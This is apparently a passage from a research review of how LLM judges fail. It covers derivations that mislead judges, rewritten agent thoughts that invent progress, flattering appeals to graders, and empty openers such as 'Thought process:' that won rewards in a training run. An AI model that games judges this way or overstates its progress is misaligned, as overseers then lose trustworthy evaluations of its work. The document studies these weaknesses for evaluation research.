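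*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, found a much wider gap. It planted 60 one-digit slips and 60 conceptual errors that misstated a rule or formula without changing any digits. Four judges caught at most about a third of the conceptual errors, counting only cases where they did not also flag the original, correct step. A judge has to know the correct rule or formula to reject a misstated one, whereas it can check a number by recomputing it.

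Mittal and Arike also read o4-mini's explanations. When it caught a bad step, it used phrases such as "does not follow" and "contradicts prior context". When it accepted one, it wrote "directly follows" or "a valid next step". They suggest that the judge falls back on plausibility in these cases instead of checking rigorously.

That may be so, but the wording is poor evidence for it. Any judge that approves a step will write something like "directly follows", whether or not the step is sound. It would be more useful to compare these explanations with the ones o4-mini wrote for the roughly 400 sound steps it correctly accepted. If those included actual checks and the mistaken ones didn't, the difference would be evidence of how the judge fails. Mittal and Arike don't report that comparison, and o4-mini accepted only 36 bad steps, which is a small sample from which to identify a "linguistic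 signature".

### Filling the gaps in an argument

A derivation can also fail by leaving something out. *LogicGraph* tests this with logic puzzles in which every step of a proof must cite the facts and rules it uses. The program Prover9 then checks whether the conclusion follows from exactly those premises.

In one puzzle, Rule 5 says that if the statements "Operational" and "Dispensers" are both true, then "Controlled" is true. (The paper shortens the puzzle's sentences to these labels.) The model QwQ-32B gave a proof that went as follows:

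1. Step 1 established "Operational".
2. Fact 2 of the puzzle supplied "Dispensers".
3. Step 2 concluded "Controlled", citing only Step 1 and Fact 2.

The two cited premises don't imply "Controlled", although the conclusion sounds reasonable. The inference also needs Rule 5, which the proof didn't cite. Prover9 rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. Another model's proof cited Rule 5 at the same point, and Prover9 and the judges all accepted that step.

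*LogicGraph* calls this "filling in the gaps". The judge has to add something to the argument to make it work, whereas a judge that only followed QwQ-32B's derivation would have found a gap at Step 2.

In this example the addition did little harm. Rule 5 was in the puzzle, so "Controlled" was true, and a human marker with the rules to hand might have excused the omission. The addition would matter far more if the missing premise were false or absent from the puzzle. Solvers do produce such steps. The paper's error analysis found many proofs with insufficient premises, and it reports that models invent intermediate claims to force a connection to the required conclusion.

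Judges can also reject valid steps. In another proof, one step correctly combined three premises (A or B is true, A rules out infection, and B rules out infection) to conclude that there is no infection. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as the judge, rejected this step. When the same model only translated the step into formal logic and Prover9 checked it, the step passed.

The human annotators, four of the paper's authors, agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's verdicts on 77.3% of steps. Agreement rose to 87.2% with thinking on and to 98.8% with translation plus Prover9. Reasoning helped considerably here, but these figures mix missed errors with false alarms, so they don't show whether it reduced the gap-filling.

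*C²-Faith* includes a cleaner test of missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate, from 0 to 4, how much of the necessary reasoning was present. Even at 70%, the judges' average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3, where 3 means that most of the relevant steps are there. GPT-4.1 recognised the gaps much better when it was also shown the complete solution and a list of the deleted steps, and its average rating for the same shortened solutions fell from 2.95 to 2.17.

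Similar problems occur in grading written proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined 50 proofs on which its automatic grader, built on OpenAI's o3, had disagreed badly with experts. The grader had given some of them high grades because their sections and lemmas matched the marking scheme, even though the central claim was false. Overall, though, it gave too much credit to 10.8% of solutions and too little to 12.2%, so it wasn't generally lenient.

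*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that applied Hall's theorem, a result about matching people with items, to a graph the student had defined wrongly at the start. The theorem is valid, but it has no bearing on that graph. The study's grading system writes a justification for each of several possible grades and then compares them. Its justification for a high grade of 6 relied on assuming that the student "implicitly corrects their definitional error mid-proof", which the proof never does. Ordinary reasoning graders gave credit item by item and ignored how the wrong definition affected the rest of the proof. A majority vote over several runs didn't help because the runs all gave similar grades.

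### Sharing the solver's misconception

A judge can also accept a wrong answer without being persuaded by the response's argument, because the judge would have given the same answer. In that case, neither hiding the derivation nor asking the judge to solve the problem first would help.

Zhou and colleagues describe how this can push a judge below chance. Suppose a question has three options, the correct answer is A, and the judge's own answer is B. If the judge accepts only responses that match its own answer, it rejects every correct response. It also accepts the wrong answer B and rejects the wrong answer C, so if those are equally common it catches half the errors. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, against 50% for random guessing. (The paper's explanation has the judge rejecting the wrong answers that match its own, which must be a slip, but the arithmetic is the same.) If the solver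 also tends to answer B, the judge catches fewer than half the errors. Balanced accuracy did fall below 50% on the hardest logical reading questions, but the paper offers this mechanism only as an explanation and doesn't count how often responses matched the judge's own answer.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to write something that met a condition, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and then judge whether their own output met it. The models that agreed with themselves most also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed clinical mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on medical exam questions.

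The link between self-agreement and mistakes rests on differences among just ten models. Within a single model, greater self-agreement on a concept didn't predict more mistakes on that concept, so the result doesn't establish that a model with a settled misconception both writes the mistake and approves it. A model that answers yes to most questions would also score well on many of the self-agreement tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from self-agreement. Still, the study undermines the idea that a model's approval of its own work is a sign of reliability.

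Whether different models make the same errors seems to depend on the task. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected 252 verdicts from language-model judges on 84 cases that a specialised grading model had confidently got wrong. The judges repeated the error in 218 verdicts, against about 121 expected. The marking criteria may have pointed clearly to one answer while the human label gave another. In that case, the judges shared a reasonable interpretation, and the error may lie partly in the label.

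*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found little overlap between the errors of more recent judges. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. In some errors, the judge seemed to treat partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement. In others, it invented extra requirements and failed good work. If these models shared deep misconceptions, their errors should have overlapped more. However, this compares judges only with each other, and a judge may still share a mistake with the model whose work it is checking.

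### What a judge's written reasoning can show

All of these failures can end in the same false acceptance, but they have different causes:

| Failure | What the judge does | What it would probably do with the problem alone |
|---|---|---|
| Following the derivation | Retraces the response's steps and accepts a false one | It may get the right answer |
| Filling a gap | Adds a premise or step that the response left out | It may get the right answer, and that knowledge may hide the gap |
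| Sharing the misconception | Already holds the same false belief as the solver | It makes the same mistake |

A transcript often fits more than one category. When Qwen2.5-72B accepted 25/36, it commented that a 2 and an odd number make an odd sum. One would expect that comment from a judge retracing GPT-4o's argument, but also from a judge that had independently overlooked the case of two 2s. Zhou and colleagues favour the first explanation, and they may be right, but telling the two apart would require the judge's answer to the problem when it isn't shown a solution. The evidence Laddha and colleagues report for "reasoning sycophancy" has the same weakness.

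A judge's transcript is better evidence of what the judge wrote than of why it reached its verdict. It can show that the judge computed its own answer, relied on a rule the response never cited, or named the faulty step. But if the transcript shows no check, the judge may still have made one. For example, OpenAI hides o4-mini's main reasoning, so the phrases that Mittal and Arike collected come from a brief explanation written afterwards.

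*QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests judges on university-level proofs, found that they sometimes identify a fatal error and still award generous partial credit. This doesn't fit any row of the table, since the judge has seen the problem and said so. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a flawed proof 0.9 out of 1, praised its structure, and never mentioned that the proof lacked a necessary assumption. These comments suggest that the structure persuaded the judge, but they don't establish it, because a judge that overlooked the missing assumption for some other reason would also need something to praise.

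*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) warns more generally that judges can give persuasive explanations that cite features that didn't cause their decisions. It recommends holding the texts fixed, changing an irrelevant cue, and checking whether the decision or the explanation changes. *The Silent Judge* (2025) did this with labels attached to pairs of responses. Judges favoured responses labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled 1950. They also favoured responses labelled "human" over those labelled "LLM", and "LLM" over "unknown". The study measured how often swapping the labels changed the verdict and how often judges cited the label as a reason, and it describes the bias as unacknowledged.

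*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses the same two measures, but it has the judge choose a response before giving a concise reason, so the reason can't have affected the choice. Reasoning judges write their reasons first, so those reasons deserve somewhat more weight as evidence, though they can still omit the deciding factor. In the label experiments, the researchers could identify the label as a cause only by changing it and seeing the verdict change, not by reading the justifications.

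## Experiments that show, hide or rewrite a response's reasoning

Researchers can test how a persuasive argument affects a judge by changing the argument and keeping the answer the same, as they can with a misleading label. Tu and colleagues ran the simplest version of this test, in which judges ruled on each answer with and without the answering model's derivation.

Tu and colleagues drew 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (short factual questions), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), GSM8K (grade-school maths) and MATH-500. Three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered them. Ten models, from Llama-3.1-8B up to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged the answers without a reference answer. The judges had to reply with one word, "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if they weren't, so a rejection may mean only that the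 judge had doubts.

Qwen3-8B got 76.8% of the Natural Questions sample wrong. These are the error rates for seven of the judges, converted from the paper's shares of all 500 answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with derivation | Correct answers rejected, answer only | Correct answers rejected, with derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
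| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 92% | 10% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

All seven of the weaker judges, including three not shown here, accepted more wrong answers when they saw the derivation. One question asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is. Qwen3-8B put the song on the wrong album, mentioned a fan who might have been in the video, wrote that it should make sure, and answered Amanda Kessel. The answer key lists Lisa Stelly. A judge can't check such a derivation by calculation, so if it can't answer the question itself, it has only the other model's fluent attempt at recall to go on.

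Seeing the derivation lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's balanced accuracy from 81% to 74%, as it came to doubt 44% of the correct answers. Its agreement with the truth still rose from 75.8% to 84.0% because most answers in this sample are wrong, which rewards strictness. Measured by balanced accuracy, seeing the derivation helped only one of the ten judges, DeepSeek-V3.1, and only from 73% to 76%.

On GSM8K, most answers are correct, so lenient judges score higher on plain agreement instead. This is why Qwen3-8B's agreement could improve there even as its false acceptance rate more than doubled. Because that sample has so few wrong answers, a set of 70 correct and 70 wrong answers from MATH-500 is a better test. On that set, Qwen3-8B accepted 53% of the wrong answers without the derivations and 84% with them. GPT-4o accepted one of the 70 without them and six with them.

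### When a stronger model writes the derivation

The strong judges' resistance depended on who had written the argument. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the Natural Questions sample, it got 53.6% wrong, and its derivations misled every judge that Tu and colleagues tested on them:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 91% |
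| GPT-4o | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 63% |

Claude also rejected more of the correct answers, 22% instead of 8%, so it hadn't just become more lenient. Its balanced accuracy fell to 57%, not far above guessing, from 90% when it judged the answers alone.

Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's derivations look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. This would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges miss more of the errors in strong solvers' work. In their preprint's abstract, Tu and colleagues warned that high-quality derivations mislead even strong judges. They left this out of the abstract published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and described the stronger judges as more selective.

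Claude's exact figures need some caution. Without derivations, Claude doubted 9% of the correct answers from Qwen3-8B, but 64% from Qwen3-14B and 71% from Qwen3-32B. These are all short answers to the same kind of question, so it is hard to see why the rates differ so much. GPT-4o's results are steadier and show the same collapse with DeepSeek's derivations.

A more important limitation, which Tu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first. In the two-by-two table of what the response shows and whether the judge reasons, the study therefore covers only the left-hand column, where the judge does not reason. It shows that derivations mislead judges that cannot check them before giving a verdict, but a reasoning judge might have caught some of the errors they missed.

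### Damaging the derivation on purpose

To see which features of a derivation matter, Tu and colleagues inserted a short passage of common knowledge at the beginning or end of derivations by Qwen3-8B. In one version the passage was true but irrelevant. In others they made some of the statements false, for example by saying that a year on Earth lasts 100 days.

Each result is the share of all answers, correct or not, that a judge accepted. In this sample, 44.8% of the answers were correct.

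| Judge | Intact derivation | True passage at the start | True passage at the end | False passage at the start | False passage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that both fluency and factual accuracy influence judges. The evidence for fluency is clearer, since the true passage alone made most judges much less willing to accept answers. Adding more false statements had no consistent effect. For instance, GPT-4o accepted more answers with the passage labelled entirely false than with the true one.

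The extra rejections weren't better judgments, though. GPT-4o accepted only 18.4% of answers when the true passage came first, so it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly all of them. The passage had no bearing on whether the answer was right, so a judge assessing only correctness should have ignored it.

Passages at the start generally had a larger effect than passages at the end. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader, who may dismiss a whole argument that starts with an error but forgive a slip near the end. But the true passage showed the same pattern, so the judges can't have been reacting only to errors. Perhaps a response that opens with unrelated trivia looks broken to them.

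Judges seem to be put off by an early flaw when it is out of place, but they seem to miss it easily when the rest of the argument builds on it, as in the primes problem. So the result also doesn't show that judges are good at spotting early mistakes.

### Explanations that support a wrong answer

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with questions about images, such as medical scans and charts. The researchers kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied the explanation. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 96 wrong and 84 correct answers, with several explanations for each. The 14 judges saw the image but no reference answer, and rated each answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct.

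The judges accepted on average 58% of the wrong answers when they came with no explanation, 70% with a plain justification, 71% with step-by-step reasoning, and 70% with an argument built on one of 41 deliberate persuasion techniques. On average, the techniques were no more effective than an ordinary explanation. Ratings of how rhetorical each technique sounded also did not correlate with how many wrong answers it led the judges to accept.

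The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, about 12% instead of 23%. Because the two changes nearly cancel out, overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Cai and colleagues separated them with signal detection theory, a method for telling apart how well someone distinguishes two things and how readily they say yes. In terms of the two error rates, it defines

discriminability: d′ = z(1 − FAR) − z(FRR)

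criterion: c = ½ [z(1 − FAR) + z(FRR)]

where z converts a rate to a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0. A higher d′ means that the judge separates correct from wrong answers better, and a lower c means that it accepts more readily. Explanations lowered c by about 0.4 on average and left d′ roughly where it was. In other words, they made the judges easier to satisfy without making them better or worse informed.

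The same formulas give a different result when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges DeepSeek's derivations. Claude's d′ falls from about 2.6 to 0.4, so it largely loses the ability to tell right answers from wrong. One reason for the difference may be that the image judges had little of this ability to lose, since their balanced accuracy was only about 60% before they saw any explanation.

Cai and colleagues included two controls. Text written as an explanation but with nothing specific to the question made the judges slightly stricter. Reasoning taken from a different question made all 14 judges much stricter. The judges were evidently responding to whether the content supported this particular answer. That is reasonable only up to a point, because a model can support a wrong answer as easily as a correct one.

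Even among answers that a judge had called definitely incorrect, it accepted 36–39% once they came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% with the generic text. Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers with explanations than without, though Luna accepted more with explanations on a separate dataset.

### Rewriting an agent's account of its work

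AI agents that carry out tasks on websites write down their reasoning before each click or text entry, so a judge can compare what an agent wrote with what it did. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests whether judges make that comparison.

The experiment used 800 recorded attempts at 659 web tasks. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrote the agent's thoughts but left every action and screenshot unchanged, so a rewrite couldn't turn a failure into a success. Nine judges then read each record and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Unlike Tu and colleagues' judges, they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

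In one task, the agent had to find a hot spring package in Beppu, Japan, from March 30 to April 2. It clicked March 31 instead of March 30, and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly marked the attempt as a failure. The agent's thoughts were then rewritten to include claims that it had selected March 30 and that the site had confirmed the date. Gemini accepted this version and wrote that the agent had applied the right filters, although the click on March 31 was still in the record.

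The study compares five ways of rewriting the agent's thoughts. Two changed only the style, making the agent sound either more confident or more careful. The other three added claims that the agent had made progress it hadn't made, that the website was causing problems, or that the task meant something slightly different. Invented progress misled the judges most, raising GPT-4o's false acceptance rate by 27 points. A confident style typically added 5 to 10 points, and a careful style had the least effect.

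According to the abstract, the rewrites raised false acceptances "by up to 90%", which is a relative increase. GPT-4o accepted 29% of failed attempts with the original thoughts and about 56% with thoughts that invented progress. Relative figures also make the stronger judges look worse than they were. Thoughts that blamed the website raised o4-mini's false acceptance rate by 117% in relative terms, but only from 6.4% to about 14%. The same kind of rewrite raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 15.6% to about 23%.

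Most of the success and failure labels also came from a model. GPT-5 labelled 500 of the attempts, after agreeing with a human annotator on all 50 tasks in a check. Errors in those labels would affect the baseline rates more than the changes after rewriting, because the comparison uses the same attempts before and after.

Invented progress still raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate by 17.5 points when the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, so difficulty reading images doesn't explain the result either. Some of the printed cases suggest that the judges changed their standards as well as their view of the facts. In one, the agent had reviewed only some of the relevant results, but the rewritten thoughts described a systematic search and the judge deemed the attempt successful.

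Real agents might not invent progress this blatantly, so the study also made a more natural comparison between two web agents that differed only in how they were told to write their thoughts. One reported problems plainly, and the other wrote confidently and played problems down. They completed nearly the same share of 50 tasks, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by about 20 and 23 percentage points.

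According to *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), a false pass certifies a broken agent and can also lead developers to select worse policies during training.

### Appeals added to wrong maths solutions

The confident rewrites described the agent's own work, but *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested remarks unrelated to the work's quality. The researchers had GPT-4o write maths solutions with deliberate errors, then added one of seven kinds of appeal. Some appeals flattered the judge or asked for sympathy, while others claimed that an expert had approved the solution or that the judge had previously given similar work high scores. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

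The appeal to past scores was the most effective single appeal. Its largest effect in the main results was on GPT-3.5, where the average score it gave on one set of competition problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19. The paper's abstract reports this as "8%", which is the increase in the score, not in the share of wrong solutions accepted. Combining two appeals had a larger effect, raising scores by up to 10.6% for Qwen2.5-14B.

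Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges are vulnerable, but they count any increase in the average score, however small, as a successful attack. GPT-4o's average rose in 14 of the 42 combinations of appeal and dataset and fell in the other 28. It gave lower scores on every dataset when a solution claimed that most people agreed with it. GPT-4o seems mostly to disregard or penalise such appeals.

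The scores without any appeal are at least as worrying. Qwen2.5-14B gave faulty solutions to MATH problems an average of 3.57 out of 5, and the appeals raised that average by at most 0.06. Partial credit is fair for a solution with one mistake, but most of the credit these judges gave did not come from flattery or claims of authority.

The effect was easier to see when the same judge compared two faulty solutions to each of 100 problems, since a small bonus matters more when two solutions are close. The judge preferred solution A 36% of the time, and 42% of the time after Hwang and colleagues added the appeal to past scores.

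### Does the judge's own reasoning protect it?

All nine judges in *Gaming the Judge* reasoned before giving a verdict, but the rewritten thoughts still misled them, so reasoning first is not enough to prevent this. The study also tested whether more reasoning helps.

With invented progress, Claude Sonnet 4's false acceptance rate rose by about 36% when the judge had 1,000 tokens for thinking and by 22% when it had 8,000. With a confident style, the rate rose by 23% and 12% respectively. These percentages also appear to be relative, because the same chart shows a 93% rise for GPT-4o, and adding 93 percentage points to its 29% baseline would exceed 100%. If Claude's baseline was 15.6%, as in the main experiment, the extra thinking reduced the effect of invented progress from roughly 6 percentage points to between 3 and 4.

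Repeating the judgment helped less. Taking a majority vote over 32 judgments instead of 4 reduced GPT-4o's relative rise with invented progress only from 93% to 84%. Voting removes mistakes that vary at random between runs, but it doesn't help when the judge accepts the same false claim in most runs.

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar partial benefit when models tried to talk one another out of correct answers. Switching on a model's thinking mode made it less likely to abandon a correct multiple-choice answer for a wrong one that another model argued for. The reduction was 3.4 points when the model saw only the other model's final argument and 10.4 points when it also saw that model's thinking. These models were defending their own answers, which is easier than judging a response to a question they can't answer.

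In contrast, when Hwang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B to explain its evaluation, persuasive appeals tended to inflate its scores more. They report that the persuasive language often appeared in the judge's justification. They tested only one judge on one dataset, and the changes in score were small, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a related failure in judges that check solutions step by step. When these judges wrongly accepted a step, their written check often repeated the error instead of redoing the calculation. The paper suggests that the judge may have decided whether to accept the step before writing the check. If so, much of its reasoning would justify a verdict it had already reached. The paper's evidence is that changing the model's internal state just before the check can make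 the judge stricter or more lenient.

These results are compatible if extra reasoning helps only when it brings in something new. Claude could use its extra thinking to go back to the screenshots, and the models in the multiple-choice test could go back to what they knew. A judge that writes just as much but only restates the response gains nothing. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies counts how often a judge's reasoning included a real check.

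### When visible reasoning is evidence

A derivation should make a judge more confident in an answer only if correct answers tend to come with better derivations than wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the answer is correct, after reading = odds before reading × P(this derivation | correct answer) ÷ P(this derivation | wrong answer)

If a model argues equally well for its correct and its wrong answers, the last two terms cancel and the judge should keep its original opinion. DeepSeek's derivations seem to have been about equally persuasive in both cases to the judges that read them. Weaker models' derivations are more likely to reveal whether the answer is correct. Tu and colleagues asked when Toyota first came to the United States. Qwen3-8B answered 1958, but its derivation mentioned that some sources give 1957 for the first import, which is the date in the answer key. Strong judges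 used the derivation to reject the answer.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, provide a way to estimate how much of a derivation's influence is evidence. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged each answer with a conflicting one from another model. If the original answer was wrong, the challenge was correct. If the original was correct, the challenge was wrong. The challenge included all of the other model's reasoning, about half of it, or none:

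| Reasoning in the challenge | Wrong challenges adopted | Correct challenges adopted |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the answer | 16% | 32% |
| About half | 34% | 52% |
| All | 45% | 66% |

Adding the full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by 35 points and of wrong answers by 29 points. The models' ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, measured by d′ from signal detection theory, barely rose, from about 0.50 to 0.54. Nearly all of the reasoning's effect was to make the models more likely to switch, whether the answer was correct or wrong. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over eight models, but it agrees with what Cai and colleagues found for images.

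The models switched answers partly out of deference to the user. When Kim and Khashabi instead showed them both answers side by side and asked which was more accurate, the models chose the challenging answer 31% of the time when it was wrong and 56% of the time when it was correct. The models also switched more often when a user just stated what the answer should be than when the user gave any argument. They adopted the stated answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a challenge with full reasoning.

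Arguments can also sway a judge when they contain no new information. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people and 17 language models to rate answers to everyday questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each answer. These only pointed out circumstances that might make the answer more or less likely, such as a dropped glass landing on a trampoline. For wrong answers, a supporting argument raised the models' ratings by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, and people's by a little under 0.5.

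Palta and colleagues also had GPT-4o argue against the correct answers, which lowered the ratings from OpenAI's models by about 1.7 points. When the models saw arguments on both sides, their ratings of correct answers still fell and their ratings of wrong answers rose slightly. The models were rating plausibility, which is a less strict standard than correctness, so a judge of maths might be harder to persuade. But the experiment shows that adding the opposing case isn't a complete remedy, since a model can argue against a correct answer too.

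Hiding the reasoning removes this influence, but it can also make judges miss real successes. When *Gaming the Judge* removed the agents' original, unaltered thoughts from the record, the share of real successes that the judges recognised fell by up to 13 points, and their declarations of success were hardly more reliable. The researchers think the judges often couldn't tell what an action was for without the agent's explanation. Warning the judges not to trust the thoughts reduced the effect of invented progress on GPT-4o from 27 to 18 points, but in general the measures that made judges harder to fool also made them miss more successes.

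A derivation can be useful even when its author is unreliable, if the judge treats it as a list of claims to check. In the hot spring task, the rewritten thoughts stated which date the agent had selected. A judge that took this statement as proof was worse off for having read it, but it could have used the statement to find the agent's click and seen that the date clicked was March 31.

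## Experiments with phrases that only look like reasoning

A false derivation may mislead a judge through its specific claims or simply because it looks like reasoning. To measure the effect of appearance alone, researchers have tested responses that announce or imitate reasoning but contain no argument. Zhao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind after a training run in which the policy came to write little except "Thought Process:" and the judge kept rewarding it.

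The experiments used ten responses that contain no answer. Four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three are English phrases that introduce reasoning without giving any: "Thought process:", "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The last three are words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each judge evaluated all ten as responses to every question in five test sets. Three sets are mathematical: GSM8K, MATH and 933 problems from AIME, a difficult American school contest. The other two contain 11,000 questions on general and scientific subjects.

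The judge also saw the question and the reference answer. The prompt for general-purpose models told the judge to compare the response's final answer with the reference, to write NO if the solution was unclear or incomplete, and to write nothing except YES or NO. None of the ten responses has a final answer, so every YES is a false acceptance. These are the rates for six judges, averaged over the five test sets:

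| Judge | All ten responses | Blank space and punctuation | English openers | Highest rate for one response on one test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 86% | 78% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 63% | 80% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 10% | 28% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 14% | 17% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 16% | 17% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 4% | 12% | 37.3% |

The blank space and punctuation serve as a baseline because they don't look like reasoning. OpenAI's judges, GPT-4o and o1, accepted the openers about three times as often as these, so the appearance of reasoning seems to matter for them. It made almost no difference for Claude 4, whose highest acceptance rate, 57.7% on MATH, was for a blank space. LLaMA3-70B accepted the openers slightly less often than the punctuation. Much of this failure is therefore unrelated to whether a response looks like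 reasoning.

Phrases similar to the openers can also fool a judge. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million words and short sentences for such phrases and tried a few on GPT-4o. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." on 50% of the GSM8K problems and "Solution:" on 37%, but "The solution" on only 8%.

Larger judges weren't safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the false acceptance rate was lowest for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters. It jumped at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model's low rate doesn't show that it judges well, because its verdicts on ordinary responses agreed with human graders hardly more than chance would produce. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the human graders more than Qwen2.5-7B did but accepted empty responses five times as often, so a developer who chose between them by their accuracy on ordinary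 responses would pick the one that is easier to fool.

### When the judge reasons before its verdict

Most of these judges had to answer in one word, but o1 reasons before it answers, regardless of what the prompt asks for. It had the lowest rate of the six. That is encouraging, but o1 also differs from GPT-4o in other ways, so its reasoning may not explain the lower rate.

For a closer comparison, Zhao and colleagues asked four open models to explain their comparison step by step before the verdict. They ran each judgment five times and took the majority verdict. The table gives false acceptance rates for one-word verdicts, followed by those for reasoning with voting:

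| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA3-70B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4% → 5.3% | 9.0% → 34.6% | 66.2% → 43.4% | 55.0% → 30.8% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% → 34.5% | 15.2% → 23.9% | 76.6% → 66.8% | 83.0% → 48.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% → 95.5% | 12.8% → 87.6% | 83.4% → 96.7% | 79.1% → 77.9% |
| MATH | 78.7% → 81.0% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 85.6% → 42.5% |
| AIME | 54.0% → 38.1% | 3.9% → 4.2% | 89.1% → 57.4% | 82.0% → 7.9% |
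| Average | 66.8% → 50.9% | 12.6% → 40.4% | 80.6% → 69.4% | 76.9% → 41.5% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that these techniques don't reliably protect a judge and can make it worse. The table supports this, but reasoning helped more often than the conclusion suggests. Three of the four judges accepted fewer empty responses on average when they reasoned. Only Qwen2.5-7B got worse overall, and it had been by far the most resistant of the four without reasoning. Every judge that reasoned still accepted at least 40% of the empty responses.

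The experiment changed reasoning and voting together, so it can't separate their effects. Voting probably isn't responsible for the large changes, though. If a judge would accept a response in 60% of runs, a majority of five independent runs accepts it 68% of the time. Voting strengthens a judge's tendency to accept or reject a response but doesn't reverse it. Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K must therefore come mainly from the reasoning, or from the prompt that asked for it.

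### Why a judge would approve an empty response

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves, find that their answer matches the reference, and write YES, overlooking that the response contributed nothing. They noticed Claude 4 sometimes doing this, and other models less often. If they are right, the judge supplies the entire derivation, which is an extreme case of filling the gaps in an argument.

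The maths results for the four judges that reasoned fit this account. All four accepted empty responses most often on GSM8K, which has the easiest problems, and least often on AIME, which has the hardest. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 87.6% of them on GSM8K and 4.2% on AIME. When the response is blank, a judge has an answer that matches the reference only if it can solve the problem itself.

Self-solving explains other results less well. Claude 4, the judge that Zhao and colleagues saw solving problems, had the opposite pattern, accepting 4.7% of empty responses on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME. LLaMA3-70B accepted 89% of empty responses on AIME even though its one-word verdicts left no room to work anything out. It may have been checking whether the reference looked like a sensible answer to the question, or it may just have been inclined to write YES. Zhao and colleagues didn't test either possibility.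 They also didn't test their separate guesses for each range of model sizes, such as that models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters notice rough similarities but can't check details.

They did run one partial test of self-solving. A judge can't solve a problem it hasn't seen, so they removed the question from the one-word prompt and left only the response and the reference:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
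|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
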